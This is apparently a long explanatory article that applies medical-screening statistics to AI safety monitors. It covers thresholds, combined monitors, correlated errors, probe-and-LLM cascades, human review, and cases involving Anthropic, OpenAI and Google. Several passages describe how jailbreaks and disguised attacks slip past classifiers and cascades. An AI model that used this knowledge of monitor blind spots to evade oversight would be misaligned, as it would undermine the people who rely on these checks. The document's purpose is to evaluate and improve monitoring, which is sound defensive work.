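A decision curve plots these values against the threshold probability, with one line for each option. The company marks the range of threshold probabilities it considers reasonable and looks for the option with the highest line across that range. In this example, flagging nothing is best above about 17%, B is best between 17% and 4%, A is best between 4% and about 0.0005%, and flagging everything is best below that. Two people who disagree about whether a miss is 100 or 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm would both choose A.

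Using a monitor is better than having none only if its PPV is higher than the threshold probability. Monitor A's PPV of 5.8% is therefore high enough for an action with a threshold probability of 1% but not 10%.

Net benefit depends on the sensitivity and specificity measured on the test set, so an easy test set will make a monitor look more valuable than it is. Net benefit also leaves out any harm that affects everyone, flagged or not, such as the loss of privacy when a program reads every conversation.

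### A threshold for each action

The harm a false alarm does depends on what happens after the flag, so a company whose monitor can trigger several actions needs several thresholds. Suppose the company with the hypothetical monitor decides that failing to show a needed banner is 1,000 times as bad as showing one needlessly, and that failing to alert a parent is 20 times as bad as alerting one wrongly. It should then show the banner at scores above 1.5 and alert parents only at scores above 3.0.

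With a single threshold of 1.5, the company would wrongly alert parents 143 times for each correct alert. If the single threshold were 3.0 instead, 217 of the harmful messages in every million would no longer get a banner. No threshold between 1.5 and 3.0 solves both problems.

Even a minor action does some harm if the company repeats it too often. When Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT's teen accounts in 2026, ChatGPT gave a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, though the Institute's experts judged that none of the prompts warranted one. The Institute worried that teenagers might stop reading such referrals before they needed one. Those referrals appeared in ChatGPT's replies, but people could learn to ignore a banner in the same way.

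Human review of a conversation takes a few minutes and intrudes somewhat on the user's privacy, so the threshold for review can be lower than the threshold for any action that follows it. Similarly, Alzheimer's blood test results can overlap between people with and without the disease, and people in the overlap may need a further test before their results can be interpreted.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a sequence of this kind for violence. Automated systems flag an account, and trained staff read the conversation in context. They can ban the user, dismiss the case or send it for a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police only when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. Users can appeal against a ban, which makes a wrong ban less harmful than a wrong police referral.

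These thresholds also need checking after launch. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that some content had got past its blocks, usually because the classifier had underestimated how severe it was, and said it was adjusting the thresholds.

### Fable 5's biology classifier

Anthropic deliberately started with a very low threshold for Claude Fable 5. When it released the model in June 2026, its classifiers blocked almost all biology questions. Opus 5, a model less capable in biology, answered the blocked questions instead. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

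Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why the company blocked so much, even though it knew this would frustrate legitimate users. Anthropic believed that Fable 5 could significantly help someone trying to build a biological weapon, and the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while it improved the classifier.

The cost rule supports this choice if the two kinds of error differ in harm as much as Anthropic believed. If helping to make a weapon is a million times as bad as giving a student a weaker answer, a question is worth blocking when it has more than a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous. Many ordinary biology questions might meet that condition, especially if the classifier can't yet tell them apart from dangerous ones.

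On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced an update that reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The company had rewritten the rules that define what the classifier should block, asked experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data. Questions about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork should now usually get through, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback.

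An 85% reduction in fallbacks could come from a higher threshold, which moves the classifier along its ROC curve and misses some dangerous questions it used to catch. It could also come from a better classifier with a higher curve, which need not miss any more than before. Retraining makes the second explanation plausible, but we can't tell which is right from the number of fallbacks alone. Suppose users ask 100,000 biology questions, ten of them from someone planning an attack, and the old classifier blocked 95,000, including all ten. After an 85% cut, the new one blocks 14,250, which could include all ten dangerous questions or only five.

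The important figure, then, is how many catches the new classifier kept. Anthropic reported verifying that the classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content (dual-use means useful for both good and harmful purposes), but it gave no figure. "Generally" could describe a sensitivity of 99% or 85%, and that difference is large for a harm that Anthropic calls potentially catastrophic.

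False alarms were also a major complaint among developers, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*. The founder of a company that routes requests between models said its users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it advertised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, and about 60% fewer on cybersecurity for some users.

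Anthropic has also begun to set different thresholds for different people. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives verified professionals access to several Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards. Attackers should be rarer among verified scientists than among the general public, and a blocked question does more harm to a working scientist. Under the cost rule, both differences call for a higher threshold.

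### ChatGPT's parental alerts

An alert to a parent should have a higher threshold than a banner, but the threshold can be set so high that alerts hardly ever arrive. Common Sense Media's institute argued in October 2026 that this had happened in ChatGPT. News reports focused on the finding that testers sent 450 prompts and received two parental alerts.

The original report is the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Testers sent the 450 prompts after OpenAI launched its teen mode in August, using one account registered to a 13-year-old and linked to a parent's account. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that 251 of the prompts warranted a crisis resource such as a helpline number. The two alerts, one about suicide or self-harm and the other about disordered eating, both arrived within an hour of testing on those topics. Before the launch, the testers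 had used another account to send 990 prompts, 541 of which warranted a crisis resource. That test also produced two alerts, one three hours and the other three days after the first serious disclosure.

Nobody can calculate the sensitivity of ChatGPT's parent alerts from this test, because the Institute did not publish the number of prompts that should have triggered one. It would be wrong to use 251 as that number and conclude that ChatGPT missed 249 alerts, because the psychiatrists were judging whether a teenager should get a crisis resource, which is a much lower bar than whether a parent should get a message. The prompts also covered conditions such as depression, mania and psychosis, while OpenAI's alerts cover suicide, self-harm, violence and eating disorders. All 450 prompts came from one account, so if OpenAI avoids sending a parent repeated alerts about the same problem, two alerts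 might be all the system would ever send.

A second test gives stronger evidence. The testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent, and played four teenagers in crisis for between five minutes and an hour. Every conversation included explicit statements about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, but none produced an alert. The results are counted by conversation, and most parents would expect an alert from each one.

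OpenAI disputes the results. It told the Associated Press that most of the testing might have finished before the parental controls became active (ABC News, *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, 2026). A representative said that OpenAI checks the parent's identity before linking two accounts, which can take several hours (Tech Times UK, *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts*, 2026). OpenAI says it has committed to sending alerts in less than an hour once the accounts are linked. Common Sense Media, which receives funding from OpenAI, stands by its findings.

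The objection applies to the new accounts but not to the account with 450 prompts, which did receive alerts. The Institute checked the new accounts and found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, but it didn't say how many were in each group. No alerts from 13 independent accounts would put a 95% upper bound of about 21% on the chance of an alert. If only three accounts had been linked for long enough, the bound would be 63%.

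The Institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's history of sensitive conversations and not on how serious any one message is. This is possible, but the accounts also differed in other ways. Those that received alerts had been linked for weeks and had sent hundreds of prompts. At least the one tested after the launch had a paid subscription, while the new accounts were free. A test that changed one of these differences at a time could separate the explanations.

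The tests also can't show whether OpenAI's threshold is too high, because nobody has published how often parents receive false alerts. One of the invented teenagers lived with an abusive father and told ChatGPT that contacting him would put her in danger. Even a correct flag could lead to an alert that harmed her, so false alarms are not the only risk of alerting parents.

### Referral to the police

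The best-documented case of a flagged account that fell below the threshold for police referral ended in a mass shooting. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a person in British Columbia. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote in a letter to the Canadian government that human reviewers then examined the account and OpenAI banned it. The reviewers did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required for a referral, so the company did not contact the police.

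The authorities say that in February 2026 the same person killed two family members at home, then five students and a teacher at a school in Tumbler Ridge. After the attack, OpenAI found that the user had opened a second account, which its system for detecting banned users had missed.

Victims' families and people who were at the school have sued OpenAI. They claim that its investigators judged the conversations a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but that the public-relations team overruled them (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that political or public-relations considerations played any part. Sam Altman, the chief executive, has apologised to the town for not alerting the police. British Columbia has also sued the company over its failure to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026,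 *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

In either version of events, the monitor flagged the right person in June 2025, and the miss came later, when people applied a higher threshold. A more sensitive classifier would not have changed their decision about the first account, though better detection of banned users might have found the second account.

OpenAI has since lowered its threshold. O'Leary wrote that a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time for the company to see a risk of imminent violence, and that it would refer the same account today. With the lower threshold, OpenAI will catch more dangerous people but also report more people who would never have hurt anyone. The letter contains no estimate of either number.

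The right threshold depends on how many other accounts looked equally worrying and came to nothing, so it can't be set from one terrible miss. If one in 1,000 such users went on to attack someone, referring all of them would mean 999 needless police inquiries for each attacker. Many people would accept that, but far fewer would if the rate were one in a million. The benefit of a referral also depends on whether it would have prevented the attack, which in this case came eight months after the flag.

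Sharon Polsky, president of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, said in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* that OpenAI was not necessarily obliged to volunteer information to the government. She asked how far private companies should have to work on behalf of the state. A lower threshold also affects people who are never reported, since users who fear a visit from the police may stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts.

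For some harms, the law sets the threshold. American companies must report to a national clearing house any apparent child sexual abuse material they find on their services, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026. Those reports concern existing material, whereas a referral for violence is a prediction about what someone will do.

Anthropic has made the opposite decision in at least one case. *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company told the police about a Claude conversation in which a woman allegedly threatened to "shoot up" a sheriff's office in Florida. Deputies arrested her at home. The arrest doesn't show that she would have carried out the threat, so it can't serve as a reference standard for whether the referral was correct. Cases like these two become public because they ended in an arrest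 or a shooting. Anyone setting the threshold would also need to count the accounts that a company left alone and that led to nothing, which are probably the most common outcome but go unreported.

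## Should monitors be combined so that any one can flag, or so that all must agree?

A company with two monitors can combine them in parallel, flagging a case when either monitor flags it, or in series, flagging it only when both do. A parallel combination catches more harmful cases but raises more false alarms, and a series combination does the reverse. The size of these effects depends on how often the monitors make the same mistakes.

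### The formulas for independent errors

Suppose first that the two monitors' errors are independent. Each monitor is then no more or less likely to misjudge a harmless message when the other has misjudged it, and the same is true of harmful messages.

In series, a harmful message needs a flag from both monitors, so the sensitivities multiply. A false alarm also needs two wrong flags, so the false-alarm rates multiply:

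series sensitivity = sensitivity₁ × sensitivity₂

series specificity = 1 − (1 − specificity₁) × (1 − specificity₂)

In parallel, the combination misses a harmful message only if both monitors miss it, and leaves a harmless one alone only if both do:

parallel sensitivity = 1 − (1 − sensitivity₁) × (1 − sensitivity₂)

parallel specificity = specificity₁ × specificity₂

If each monitor has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, these are the results for a million messages at a prevalence of 0.05%:

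| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Caught | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One monitor | 90% | 95% | 450 | 49,975 | 0.9% |
| Two in parallel | 99% | 90.25% | 495 | 97,451 | 0.5% |
| Two in series | 81% | 99.75% | 405 | 2,499 | 14% |

Requiring all monitors to agree loses a tenth of the catches a single monitor would make and removes 95% of its false alarms. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* extends the formulas to any number of medical tests and concludes that adding tests that must all agree is appealing when the disease is unlikely.

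Switching from series (both monitors must flag) to parallel (either can flag) adds 90 catches and about 95,000 false alarms, so parallel is better only if a miss is more than about 1,055 times as bad as a false alarm. Some companies might accept that ratio for a helpline banner, but few would for a message to a parent. A company can also use both rules at once by showing the banner when either monitor flags and sending the conversation to a reviewer only when both do.

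### What happens when errors overlap

Independent errors are unlikely in practice. A novelist's scene about suicide could fool two monitors for the same reason. Statisticians allow for this by adding a covariance to each formula. Among harmful cases, the covariance is the share that both monitors flag, minus the share that both would flag if their errors were independent. Among harmless cases, it is the same difference for false alarms. Mathevon, Foucras and colleagues (2017), in *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, give the formulas, which in this notation are:

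series sensitivity = sensitivity₁ × sensitivity₂ + covariance (harmful)

series specificity = 1 − [(1 − specificity₁) × (1 − specificity₂) + covariance (harmless)]

parallel sensitivity = 1 − [(1 − sensitivity₁) × (1 − sensitivity₂) + covariance (harmful)]

parallel specificity = specificity₁ × specificity₂ + covariance (harmless)

The covariance has an upper limit because the harmful messages that both monitors flag can't outnumber those that the less sensitive monitor flags. For the monitors in the example, the limit is 0.90 − 0.81 = 0.09 for harmful messages and 0.95 − 0.9025 = 0.0475 for harmless ones. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* uses half the limit to represent moderate dependence. When two monitors have equal error rates, half the limit corresponds to a correlation of 0.5.

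| Correlation of errors | Series sensitivity | Series false-alarm rate | False alarms per million | PPV |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 81.0% | 0.25% | 2,499 | 14% |
| 0.1 | 81.9% | 0.73% | 7,246 | 5.3% |
| 0.25 | 83.3% | 1.44% | 14,368 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 85.5% | 2.63% | 26,237 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 90.0% | 5.00% | 49,975 | 0.9% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the PPV falls from 14% to 1.6%, and most of that drop occurs by 0.1. Each monitor still wrongly flags only 5% of harmless messages. But when one monitor wrongly flags a message, the chance that the other does too is 52.5% instead of 5%, so requiring both to agree removes fewer than half of the false alarms.

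The parallel combination also gains less. Its sensitivity is 94.5% instead of 99%, because each monitor catches only 45% of what the other misses.

The independence formulas can be far from the truth, as a stool test for bowel cancer shows. In *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) looked at 1,309 patients with symptoms who took the test twice. The first test found 9 of the 10 cancers. If the two tests' errors had been independent, counting a positive result on either one should have raised the sensitivity from 90% to 99%. It stayed at 90% because the second test missed the same patient.

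Ten cancers are too few to prove much, but the 1,299 patients without cancer show the same pattern. The first test was wrongly positive for 129 of them and the second for 111. If the errors had been independent, about 11 people would have had two false positives, but 63 did. The test detects blood, so someone who bleeds for a reason other than cancer may well test positive both times.

### Why similar monitors err together

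Two monitors built on language models may share training data, an architecture or a developer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company had more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so the errors of the two best monitors on the market may not be independent.

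That measure doesn't work for a monitor with only two outputs, because two monitors that are both wrong about a message must have given the same answer. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used the phi coefficient instead, which is the ordinary correlation between two lists of zeros and ones. Each model gets a 1 for every item it misjudges and a 0 for the rest. Kohli then converted the average phi into the number of independent votes that a panel of k models is worth:

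effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1) × average phi]

Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. Their average phi was 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but if their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. Adding more models of this kind wouldn't help much, because any number of them would be worth at most 1/0.39, or about 2.6, independent votes. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, and models may agree more on clearer ones.

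The same pattern appears in other tasks. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten language-model judges provided as much evidence as 2.9 independent ones on a dataset of paired replies about safety. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested groups of three models on medical questions. Many of the groups' high-risk errors were unanimous, so no rule for combining votes could have corrected them.

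Tests that look for different things overlap less in the cases they catch. Mathevon and colleagues gave 1,197 sheep three tests for paratuberculosis, a bowel infection. Two tests looked for antibodies in the blood and one for the bacterium's DNA in the faeces. Among infected sheep, the covariance between the two antibody tests was about three-quarters of its maximum, but there was no evidence of covariance between the antibody tests and the DNA test. Counting a sheep as positive if either antibody test was positive would raise sensitivity by only about 3 or 4 percentage points over using one of them alone. Adding an antibody test to the DNA test in the same way raised sensitivity by 9 points, from 47.5% to 56.6%.

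The sheep study also shows the danger of treating agreement between tests as proof that they are right. The researchers had no perfect reference standard, so they estimated each test's accuracy from how the three results agreed. They estimated the antibody tests' sensitivities at 70% and 80% when they assumed the tests' errors were independent, but both estimates fell to about 17% when they allowed for shared errors.

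### Measuring the overlap

To measure the overlap, a company has to run both monitors on the same labelled cases and calculate phi, the correlation between their errors, separately for harmful and harmless cases. Pooling the two groups would hide a problem if the monitors shared their false alarms but not their misses. If two monitors each wrongly flag 500 of 10,000 harmless messages and their errors are independent, they should both flag about 25 of the same messages. If they both flag 262 of the same messages, phi is 0.5.

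Published error rates can't replace this test. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* points out that makers of medical tests typically don't report dependence between tests, which is one reason researchers assume there is none. Without that information, we can only put limits on the combined accuracy, some of which are given in *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias*. For the two monitors in the example, the series sensitivity must be between 80% and 90%, and the false-alarm rate between 0% and 5%. At a prevalence of 0.05%, the PPV could therefore be anything from 0.8% to 100%.

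### A sensitive test, then a specific one

Medicine often uses series combination in two steps. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* describes how HIV testing starts with a highly sensitive test to pick out everyone who might be infected, then uses a highly specific one to confirm who is. The confirmatory test can be slower and more expensive because only people who test positive on the first test take it.

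When both monitors must agree, which one runs first affects the cost but not the final error rates. Suppose a cheap monitor with 99% sensitivity and 90% specificity reads a million messages, 500 of them harmful. It passes on 495 harmful messages and 99,950 harmless ones, so the expensive monitor has to read only a tenth of the traffic. If the expensive monitor has 95% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, it flags 470 of the harmful messages and 100 of the harmless ones, for a PPV of 82%.

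That calculation uses the expensive monitor's specificity on ordinary messages, but it will receive only messages the cheap one flagged. If its specificity on those is 99%, it raises 1,000 false alarms and the PPV falls to 32%. A company should therefore test a confirmatory monitor on messages the cheap monitor has flagged. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* makes the same point about medical tests. If two tests are dependent, the second test's sensitivity and specificity differ between people who tested positive on the first and people who tested negative.

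### The Gemini probes

A cascade is a system that passes some cases from a stage that uses less compute to one that uses more. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) studied a cascade for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The results informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes while processing a prompt. Because the model has to compute these anyway, the probe adds very little computation. Having a second language model read every prompt takes more than 10,000 times as much.

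The cascade has two thresholds. If the probe's score is below the lower one, the prompt passes, and if it is above the upper one, the prompt gets a flag. Between the two, a language model decides. This is neither a series nor a parallel combination, because the probe can settle a case either way without a second opinion. The sensitivity is:

share of harmful prompts above the upper threshold + share in the middle × language model's sensitivity on those

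The same formula gives the false-alarm rate if it uses the shares of harmless prompts and the language model's false-alarm rate. Suppose 70% of harmful prompts score above the upper threshold and 25% fall in the middle, where the language model catches 90% of them. The cascade then catches 92.5% of harmful prompts. The language model can't catch the 5% below the lower threshold because they never reach it.

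The next table compares the researchers' chosen probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2025, when each works alone.

| | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---:|---:|
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| False alarms on harmless security conversations | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Misses on short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% |
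| Misses on attacks spread over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Misses on attacks using known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Misses on attacks that another model disguised | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Weighted error | 2.6% | 2.0% |

A jailbreak is wording designed to get round a model's safeguards. The weighted error combines these rates with two for very long prompts. When choosing the probe's threshold, the researchers weighted a percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as a percentage point of misses. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, this would mean treating a miss as about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

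The probe and Flash are good at different things, so combining them can work better than using either alone. When the probe passed 8% of prompts to Flash, the weighted error was lower than for either one. Past a certain point, sending more prompts to Flash made the results worse, because Flash replaced correct probe verdicts with wrong ones. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. If all prompts cost about the same, passing on 8% would cost about a twelfth as much as running Flash on everything, so the 8% and the fiftieth probably describe different settings.

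The cost saving is much more certain than the gain in accuracy, because the error bars are wide and overlap at most settings. The probe reads Flash's own activations, so the two stages may make the same errors, and the researchers did not report how correlated the stages' errors were. Every method they tested missed a substantial share of the disguised attacks unless it raised far too many false alarms.

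### GuardChain and confident mistakes

Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, built GuardChain, a three-stage pipeline for detecting jailbreaks. A list of text patterns catches some prompts immediately. A conventional classifier called LightGBM, which runs on ordinary processors, scores the rest. If its score is within 0.15 of the cut-off, a small language model called Mamba decides.

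On prompts from the same sources as the training data, the patterns decided about 18% of cases, LightGBM 80% and Mamba 2%. But the pipeline did worse than either classifier alone. Its F1 score, an average of PPV and sensitivity that is low if either is low, was 0.911, compared with 0.968 for LightGBM and 0.960 for Mamba. Most of the drop appeared when the researchers put the patterns in front of LightGBM, probably because later stages couldn't correct the patterns' wrong decisions.

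On jailbreaks from unfamiliar sources, LightGBM labelled 72% of the attacks as harmless with high confidence, so the pipeline never passed them to Mamba. The pipeline caught only about 40% of the attacks, although Mamba alone caught 97.5%. Widening the band of uncertain scores from 0.05 to 0.15 helped, but it still missed attacks that LightGBM had scored far on the wrong side of the cut-off.

Sending every prompt to Mamba wouldn't have solved the problem either. Its published accuracy figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 41 of the 100 harmless prompts among the 3,296 unfamiliar ones. Its PPV on this test was 98.7% only because 97% of the prompts were attacks.

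Although Mamba and another low-compute classifier usually fail on different prompts, their errors are clearly correlated. Majhi and colleagues argue that the stages complement each other because only 23% of the two classifiers' errors overlapped. But Mamba was wrong on only about 4% of prompts, so if the errors were independent, it should have been wrong on about 4% of the other classifier's errors, less than a fifth of the observed overlap.

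A cascade needs some way to notice when its low-compute first stage is confidently wrong. One option is to send the high-compute second stage a small random sample of the prompts that the first stage has passed. If the second stage flags many of them, the first stage is probably missing a new kind of attack.

### Human review as the last stage

When reviewers must confirm a flag before anything happens, they are one more stage in series. They have a sensitivity and a specificity of their own, and they can do only so much work. Suppose they take three minutes per message, recognise 95% of the harmful messages they read and clear 98% of the harmless ones. For the monitors with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the results per million messages are:

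| Before review | Flags to read | Hours of work | Caught after review | False alarms after review | PPV after review |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Two in parallel, independent | 97,946 | 4,897 | 470 | 1,949 | 19% |
| One monitor | 50,425 | 2,521 | 428 | 1,000 | 30% |
| Two in series, correlation 0.5 | 26,664 | 1,333 | 406 | 525 | 44% |
| Two in series, independent | 2,904 | 145 | 385 | 50 | 89% |

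A company that planned its staffing on the assumption that the monitors' errors were independent would need nine times as many reviewers as planned if the correlation turned out to be 0.5. If it couldn't hire them, most flags would go unread, and any harmful cases among those would be missed. A team that reads a random 40% of its flags can't catch more than about 40% of the harmful cases, however good its judgement. It would catch more by reading the highest-scoring flags first.

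The table also assumes that reviewers' errors are independent of the monitors'. Reviewers who can see a monitor's score or explanation may defer to it, which would make them less useful as a check. They could instead judge some flagged conversations without seeing either, mixed with some that no monitor had flagged.

In the audit of Ash, the judge read each conversation four times, which was like using four very similar monitors. When Stamatis and colleagues began to require three flags instead of one, the number of conversations the psychologists read fell from 276 to 68, and the share in which they confirmed a risk rose from 16% to 51%.

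The stricter rule seems to have missed few failures, meaning cases in which a user at risk got no crisis resources. In the September sample, the judge had flagged 318 conversations only once or twice, and none of them was a failure. The three known failures had all received three or four flags. Zero failures in 318 conversations puts the upper 95% bound on the failure rate among conversations with one or two flags at 0.94%.

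### Many messages from one user

A single monitor that reads every message a person sends is also a parallel combination, since any one message can trigger a flag. This is why a small error rate per message became a large one per user in the earlier example of 20 messages. If its errors are independent, a monitor with a specificity of 99.9% has a 63% chance of at least one false flag over 1,000 harmless messages (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). To keep that chance below 1%, the monitor would need a specificity of about 99.999%.

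The same effect raises sensitivity. A monitor that catches half of harmful messages would catch 97% of users who send five of them, again if its errors are independent.

Correlated errors make both figures smaller. Suppose the false alarms all come from 2% of users, such as novelists and nurses, and the monitor wrongly flags 5% of their messages. The overall specificity is still 99.9%, but after 1,000 messages each, only 2% of users have been wrongly flagged, about 50 times each. Per-message specificity can be the same whether a monitor wrongly flags most users once or a few users constantly.

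False positives also accumulate when people repeat a medical screening test. *The cumulative false-positive rate in colorectal cancer screening* modelled a stool test with a specificity of 98%. Of people with no cancer or precancerous growths at age 50, about 18% would have a false positive by age 74 if they took the test every two years. Testing every year would raise that to about 30%.

PPV can also fall from one round to the next. *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test* reports three yearly rounds of a blood test in the NHS-Galleri trial. Correct positives fell from 419 to 261 and then 257, probably because the first round found many cancers that had built up over several years. False positives numbered 303, 257 and 304, so the PPV fell from 58% to 50% and then 46%. A newly launched monitor's PPV might fall in a similar way if many of its early flags identify users who have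 been in difficulty for a long time. The fall might be smaller, though, because users can enter a crisis at any time.

One remedy is to require several flags before taking a serious step. Fanshawe and colleagues describe medical versions of this rule, in which a person counts as positive after at least k positive results in n tests. With a specificity of 99.9% and independent errors, 1,000 harmless messages have an 8% chance of producing at least three false flags, compared with a 63% chance of producing at least one. A monitor with 90% sensitivity would still flag 99% of users who send five harmful messages at least three times. But the three-flag rule would miss someone who states a plan once and then stops writing, so a company would need a separate rule for a single very high score. The novelist, with 50 false flags, would trigger the rule whether it required one flag or three.

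## Does a flag prevent harm?

A monitor can flag the right people without making any of them safer, because any benefit comes from what happens after the flag, such as a call to a helpline. Medical screening has the same limitation, so health authorities don't adopt a programme just because its test is accurate.

### What medicine asks of a screening programme

In 1968, Wilson and Jungner set out ten criteria for screening programmes in a report for the World Health Organization. Only two are about the test itself, which should be suitable and acceptable to the population. Most of the others are about the disease, its treatment and the cost. These are the criteria that matter most for a suicide-risk monitor on a general chatbot:

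| Criterion | Does the monitor meet it? |
|---|---|
| The condition is an important health problem | Yes |
| The test is acceptable to the population | Unknown, since users don't choose whether a monitor reads their conversations |
| Doctors understand how the condition develops | Partly, since they can't tell which people with suicidal thoughts will act on them |
| There is an accepted treatment | For some people |
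| Facilities for diagnosis and treatment are available | In some places |
| There is an agreed policy on whom to treat | No, since each company sets its own |

The treatment criterion is hard to meet. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) reports that dialectical behaviour therapy, a structured form of psychotherapy, has reduced suicidal thoughts in young people, but the evidence for most other psychological and social interventions is weak or insufficient. *Suicide Prevention in Youth* reviews several recent large randomised trials, and none of the interventions tested reduced suicidal thoughts or attempts.

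Evaluators also need to show that people do better with a screening programme than without it. Survival after diagnosis can't establish this. If a cancer kills people at 70 whether doctors find it at 65 or at 68, finding it earlier raises survival after diagnosis from two years to five without lengthening anyone's life. Survival among flagged users could mislead in a similar way, because nearly everyone with suicidal thoughts survives the year whether or not a monitor flags them. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial that offers screening to one group and not to another.

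### Predicting who will attempt suicide

*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies of algorithms that predict suicide or hospital-treated self-harm, mostly from health records. The studies covered 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or self-harm. Average sensitivity ranged from 45% to 82%, and specificity from 91% to 95%, depending on the outcome and the study design. The likelihood ratio of a high-risk result was between 6.5 and 9.9.

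Spittal and colleagues then considered a hypothetical algorithm with a likelihood ratio of 10 in six populations. The odds form of Bayes' theorem gives these PPVs:

| Outcome within a year | Prevalence | PPV |
|---|---:|---:|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| Self-harm, general population | 1.5% | 13% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2.0% | 17% |
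| Self-harm after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 6.5% | 41% |
| Further self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% |

They concluded that such algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment, and no better than older risk questionnaires. Most of the studies had a high or unclear risk of bias, so even these figures may be optimistic. The researchers recommend assessing the needs of every patient treated in hospital for self-harm and offering them all effective aftercare, without first sorting them by risk.

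A PPV of 0.1% might still justify showing people a helpline number, but not admitting them to a psychiatric ward, a treatment doctors have traditionally reserved for high-risk patients.

American guidance also varies with the population. According to Spittal and colleagues, the US Preventive Services Task Force doesn't recommend screening for suicide risk in primary care. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, recommends asking all behavioural health patients over 12 about suicidal thoughts.

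### Detecting a thought or predicting an act

A chatbot company could fairly reply that its monitor has to detect suicidal thoughts a user is expressing now, whereas the algorithms in the review predicted who would harm themselves in the future. Spittal and colleagues excluded studies whose only outcome was suicidal thoughts, so the review's accuracy figures don't apply to detecting such thoughts.

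Detection can be much more accurate than prediction. Verily's filter had a likelihood ratio of about 124 on its own test messages, but only 7 on the harder second dataset, which is within the range Spittal and colleagues found for prediction. Zuromski and colleagues, who work for the American helpline Crisis Text Line, point out that a monitor often has to recognise risk from incomplete information spread over several messages or sessions. They found almost no research on how well the monitors in consumer chatbots do this.

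If a flag is meant to help with present distress, accurate detection is enough to justify offering support. Someone who says they want to die has a reason to see a helpline number whether or not they would ever attempt suicide. But accurate detection does not by itself show that a monitor prevents suicides, or that a particular user is about to die and needs a visit from the police.

Far more people seriously consider suicide than die by it. In the United States, about 13.2 million adults reported serious thoughts of suicide, according to *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*. About 48,000 people died by suicide in 2022, according to Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*. A monitor that flagged all of those adults and no one else would therefore flag about 270 people for each death,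 so its PPV as a predictor of death within a year would be below 0.4%. Someone who tells a chatbot about a specific plan is probably at higher risk than the average person in that group, but how much higher can't be estimated from the national figures.

### The number needed to screen

The number needed to screen is the number of cases a programme has to screen for one to benefit. In medicine, the benefit is often one death prevented. For a monitor, the formula is:

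number needed to screen = 1 / (prevalence × sensitivity × share of detected cases helped)

If prevalence is 0.05%, sensitivity is 99% and one in ten detected cases is helped, the monitor must screen 1 / (0.0005 × 0.99 × 0.1), or about 20,000, messages to help one case. At a specificity of 99.2%, it would also raise about 160 false alarms for each case helped.

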